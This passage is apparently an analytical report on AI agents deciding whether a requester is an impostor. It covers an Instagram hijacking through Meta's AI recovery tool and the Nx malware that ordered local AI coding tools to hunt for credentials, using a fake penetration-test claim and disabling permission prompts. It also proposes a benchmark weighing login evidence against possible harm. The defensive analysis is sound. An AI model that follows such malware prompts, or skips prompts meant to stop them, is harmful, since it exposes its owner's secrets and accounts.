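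A model quicker to refuse suspicious requests would have reduced the damage, but the check would still have been necessary. If the model had stopped 90% of the impostors, the rest would still have taken about 2,000 accounts, and those it turned away could have tried again. A working comparison of the two addresses would have stopped all of them, however they phrased the request.

The hackers said their method failed on every account that had two-factor authentication, and Krebs thinks even a texted code would probably have been enough to stop them. The tool could reset a password, but the impostor still needed the owner's phone to log in. An AI recovery tool that could also register a new phone, as some human help desks have done for impostors, would need a separate check before doing so.

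The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved. Cancelling unused links would not stop an impostor who had already set a new password, which may explain the later hijackings. The compulsory authentication check would stop such an impostor, but Meta's letter gives no date for it, so it may not have been in place yet.

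### A correct password after a reset

Once an impostor had chosen a new password, every login with it was valid. The owner's old password no longer worked, so for a while nearly all the successful password logins to that account would have been the impostor's. If an agent working inside the account was told only that the password was correct, it would have had no warning that the user was an impostor.

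The agent would learn more from the credential's history. Suppose 20% of impostors' sessions and 0.2% of owners' sessions start within a day of a password reset through an address new to the account (both figures are invented). Such a recent reset is then 100 times as likely in an impostor's session as in an owner's, which raises the probability of an impostor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1%. That is enough reason to ask for a check before changing other security settings or sending money, though not to accuse anyone. The login system has this history and could pass it to the agent along with the time and method of the login.

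Meta already used such clues elsewhere. Its March announcement describes an AI system that prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which might have looked harmless to a human reviewer on its own. In the Instagram hijackings, impostors who imitated the owner's location would have removed the clue of a login from a new place. The password change was still there, but it looks less suspicious when the company's own support tool has just helped with it.

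### Malware that gave orders to AI tools

The Instagram impostor started outside the account, but in the attack on Nx, a widely used program for building software, the instructions came from inside the owner's own session. In August 2025, attackers stole the token Nx's developers used to publish new versions and released malicious ones. Nx's *s1ngularity postmortem* explains that installing these versions ran a script that searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use local AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public page on GitHub, a site where developers store code.

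The login gave the AI tools no sign that the requests came from the malware. The developer had installed and signed in to the tool, the computer was the right one, and its network address was familiar. Even a session bound to the device would have looked normal, because the malware was running on that device. Each of these details was about equally likely whether the malware or the owner was giving orders, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

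Two security companies analysed the stolen data the attackers had posted. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found AI tools on 33% of the compromised systems. The malware asked the tools for a list of promising files, but only 95 of the 366 systems where it targeted a tool (26%) produced one. GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, and some said they wouldn't run what looked like an attempt to collect credentials.

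But most of the other 271 cases may not have been refusals. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that about half of the victims had an AI tool and that the tools helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of its requests, and Gemini refused less often. Other attempts failed because the owner had run out of credit, the tool had the wrong settings, or it still needed the owner's approval to run without permission prompts.

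By default, Gemini could read only the folder it was working in. This restriction stopped attackers in almost a quarter of its interactions, which made it about as effective as refusals were for Claude. It worked even if Gemini didn't recognise an impostor, and attackers couldn't weaken it by rewording their requests, although a requester who controlled the settings might have switched it off.

Even the successful searches found little. Many covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches had exposed. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, mostly through ordinary code without AI.

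### What the tools could have noticed

The main clue was the malware's request. One version asked the tools to search much of the disk for files that might hold cryptocurrency wallets, passwords or keys. It did this in a single command, with no earlier conversation, and used options that turned off the tools' permission prompts. Developers also run AI tools from unsupervised scripts, so the single command is weak evidence by itself. Searching for wallets is much rarer in ordinary programming work than running a scripted command.

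Suppose malware makes 1 in 100,000 of the unsupervised requests that an AI agent receives on someone's computer, and always asks for a list of wallets and keys. Suppose the owner asks for such a list in 1 in 10,000 requests. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, which raises the odds that a request for the list comes from malware to 0.1, a probability of about 9%. The requester is still probably the owner, but a check would take a few seconds and could protect every credential on the machine. The agent would have to send the check to the owner's phone or a separate window, because the malware could answer a question asked in the same session.

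The attackers changed the wording as they released new versions. In one version, they told the AI tool that it was carrying out an authorised penetration test, a simulated attack that the owner had agreed to. Wiz found that this phrase led to refusals. The claim was a mild warning sign, because people rarely say that they have permission to search their own computers. In a later version, the attackers dropped the claim and asked only for a list of settings and log files.

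The refusals that GitGuardian describes were based on the apparent purpose of the request, so an owner who asked for the same search might also have been refused. Such refusals help when an impostor's request looks harmful, but they offer much less protection when the impostor asks for something an owner might want, such as a list of settings files or a summary of the week's mail.

After the AI tools had finished, attackers used the stolen tokens on 28 August to enter developers' GitHub accounts and make private code public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 collections of code, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 collections. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens that Wiz examined were still valid that morning, more than a day after GitHub had removed the pages where they appeared. According to Wiz, the attackers connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's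 location. GitHub therefore received valid tokens over an unusual connection, much like the unfamiliar device in the firm's example.

The intruders who used stolen Claude sessions in August 2026 could have used up their victims' allowances with ordinary questions or programming tasks, so an agent would have had little chance of noticing them from the text of the requests. The provider can more easily detect them, because it can see when one session is used from two distant places or when usage suddenly jumps.

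### Existing tests of agents

An incident shows how a particular agent failed, but not how the same agent would have behaved with a different login or less at stake. Controlled tests can vary these conditions. In the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent handles customer-service requests in a simulated shop or airline, with another language model playing the customer. The agent has tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy to follow. In the shop, the policy requires the agent to identify each customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else, even if the customer has already supplied an account number.

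GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, but later models have done much better. An agent can score well without being able to keep impostors out, because the simulated customers are generally who they claim to be and the scoring compares the final state of the shop's records with the correct one. An agent that skips the identity check but changes the right order can therefore pass.

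The policy's check is also weak against an impostor who has access to the customer's email account, since they know the email address and can find the name and postcode in any delivery notice.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update their estimates by Bayes' rule in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed models a series of coin flips and examined the models' predictions for the next one. The models often started with a biased expectation, but then adjusted to the flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from that initial bias.

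A poor initial estimate of the chance of an impostor could lead an agent to mishandle a request on a bank account. When somebody asks for a new recovery address, an agent that started from 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 would put the odds of an impostor at about 2.1 to 1 instead of 0.021 to 1, even if its arithmetic was correct. It would then hold a request that it should only check.

Models updated less on new evidence in a second study. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds and learn the user's preferences from their choices. An ideal Bayesian assistant kept improving, while most of the ordinary models improved little after the first round. Training the models to imitate the ideal assistant's guesses helped, and the improvement carried over to other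 kinds of recommendation.

The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, so the results are a poor guide to what an agent can do in late 2026. The tasks also differ from the firm's problem, because coin flips and flight preferences provide plenty of evidence about common events, while an agent in an account has a few clues about a rare one. None of the three studies varies login strength and possible harm together.

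### A test that varies the login and the harm

A better test would put the agent in a simulated office with a mailbox and a bank account and give it the same request many times, always in the same words. The testers would change only the evidence about the session and the harm an impostor could do. The agent could act, ask for further proof of identity, or hold the request.

The table gives the best answer for a payment to a new payee in nine situations. It uses the earlier formulas and the assumptions that a check costs €0.50 and stops 90% of impostors, and that refusing the owner costs €50. The odds already account for the request.

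| Odds of an impostor | Possible loss €100 | Possible loss €5,000 | Possible loss €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50,000 | Act | Act | Check |
| 1 to 1,000 | Act | Check | Check |
| 1 to 2 | Check | Hold | Hold |

An agent that always asked for a check would get four of the nine right. One that looked only at the sum could get at most five, and one that looked only at the odds could get six. An agent has to use both the sum and the odds to get more than six right.

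The testers should run three versions, because an agent can fail for different reasons. In the first, the instructions state the odds that the user is an impostor, so the agent only has to weigh them against the harm. In the second, the instructions give a base rate and how often each clue appears among owners and among impostors, and the agent has to combine them. In the third, the agent sees what it might see in real use, such as a password login from a new laptop, and can look up the service's security statistics if it thinks to. An agent that passes the first two versions but fails the third can do the arithmetic but doesn't do it unprompted.

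Impostors may prefer certain sums, so the amount of a payment can be a clue to who is making it. In the second and third versions, the testers could keep the amount fixed and change how much of it the bank could recover. This would change the possible loss without changing the odds that the payer is an impostor, provided that owners and impostors are equally likely to make either kind of payment.

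The score should count wrongful help and wrongful refusal separately. For the €5,000 payment, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the requester is an impostor, paying without checking costs an average of €5 per genuine request, checking costs €1, and holding the payment costs €50. An agent that checks 80% of the time and holds the rest costs an average of €10.80, more than twice as much as one that always pays without checking. A benchmark that counted only money sent to impostors would still rank the first agent higher.

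In the basic version the agent sees the same text whoever is asking, so the testers can measure how often it chooses each action and calculate the average loss from the odds, without simulating 50,000 owners for every impostor. Running each of the nine situations 100 times in each of the three versions would take 2,700 runs. If an agent held the request in 20 of 100 runs, the true rate would probably be between about 12% and 28%.

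Detecting rare mistakes takes more test runs, which matter most where the harm is greatest. An agent that never wrongly pays in 100 runs could still do so about 3% of the time. For the €100,000 payment, with one impostor for every two genuine requests, that error rate would cost an average of €1,500 per genuine request, 30 times the cost of holding every request. After 10,000 runs without a mistake, the average would be about €15.

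Another set of runs should let the requester argue with the agent. One simulated requester would be a bookkeeper whose phone and laptop really have been stolen, and another would be an impostor telling the same story. The two might write different things, so the testers would need to label which was which and count the agent's errors for each. They could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as how fluently the requester writes, to see whether the agent suspects some owners more than others.

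Finally, the tools should sometimes be faulty. In half of the runs, the simulated bank would correctly refuse to pay a new payee without a passkey, and in the other half it would accept the order, much as Meta's system accepted an unfamiliar address. The agent would have the written rule and the login details in both cases, so comparing them would show how often it stops a payment that the software should have blocked.
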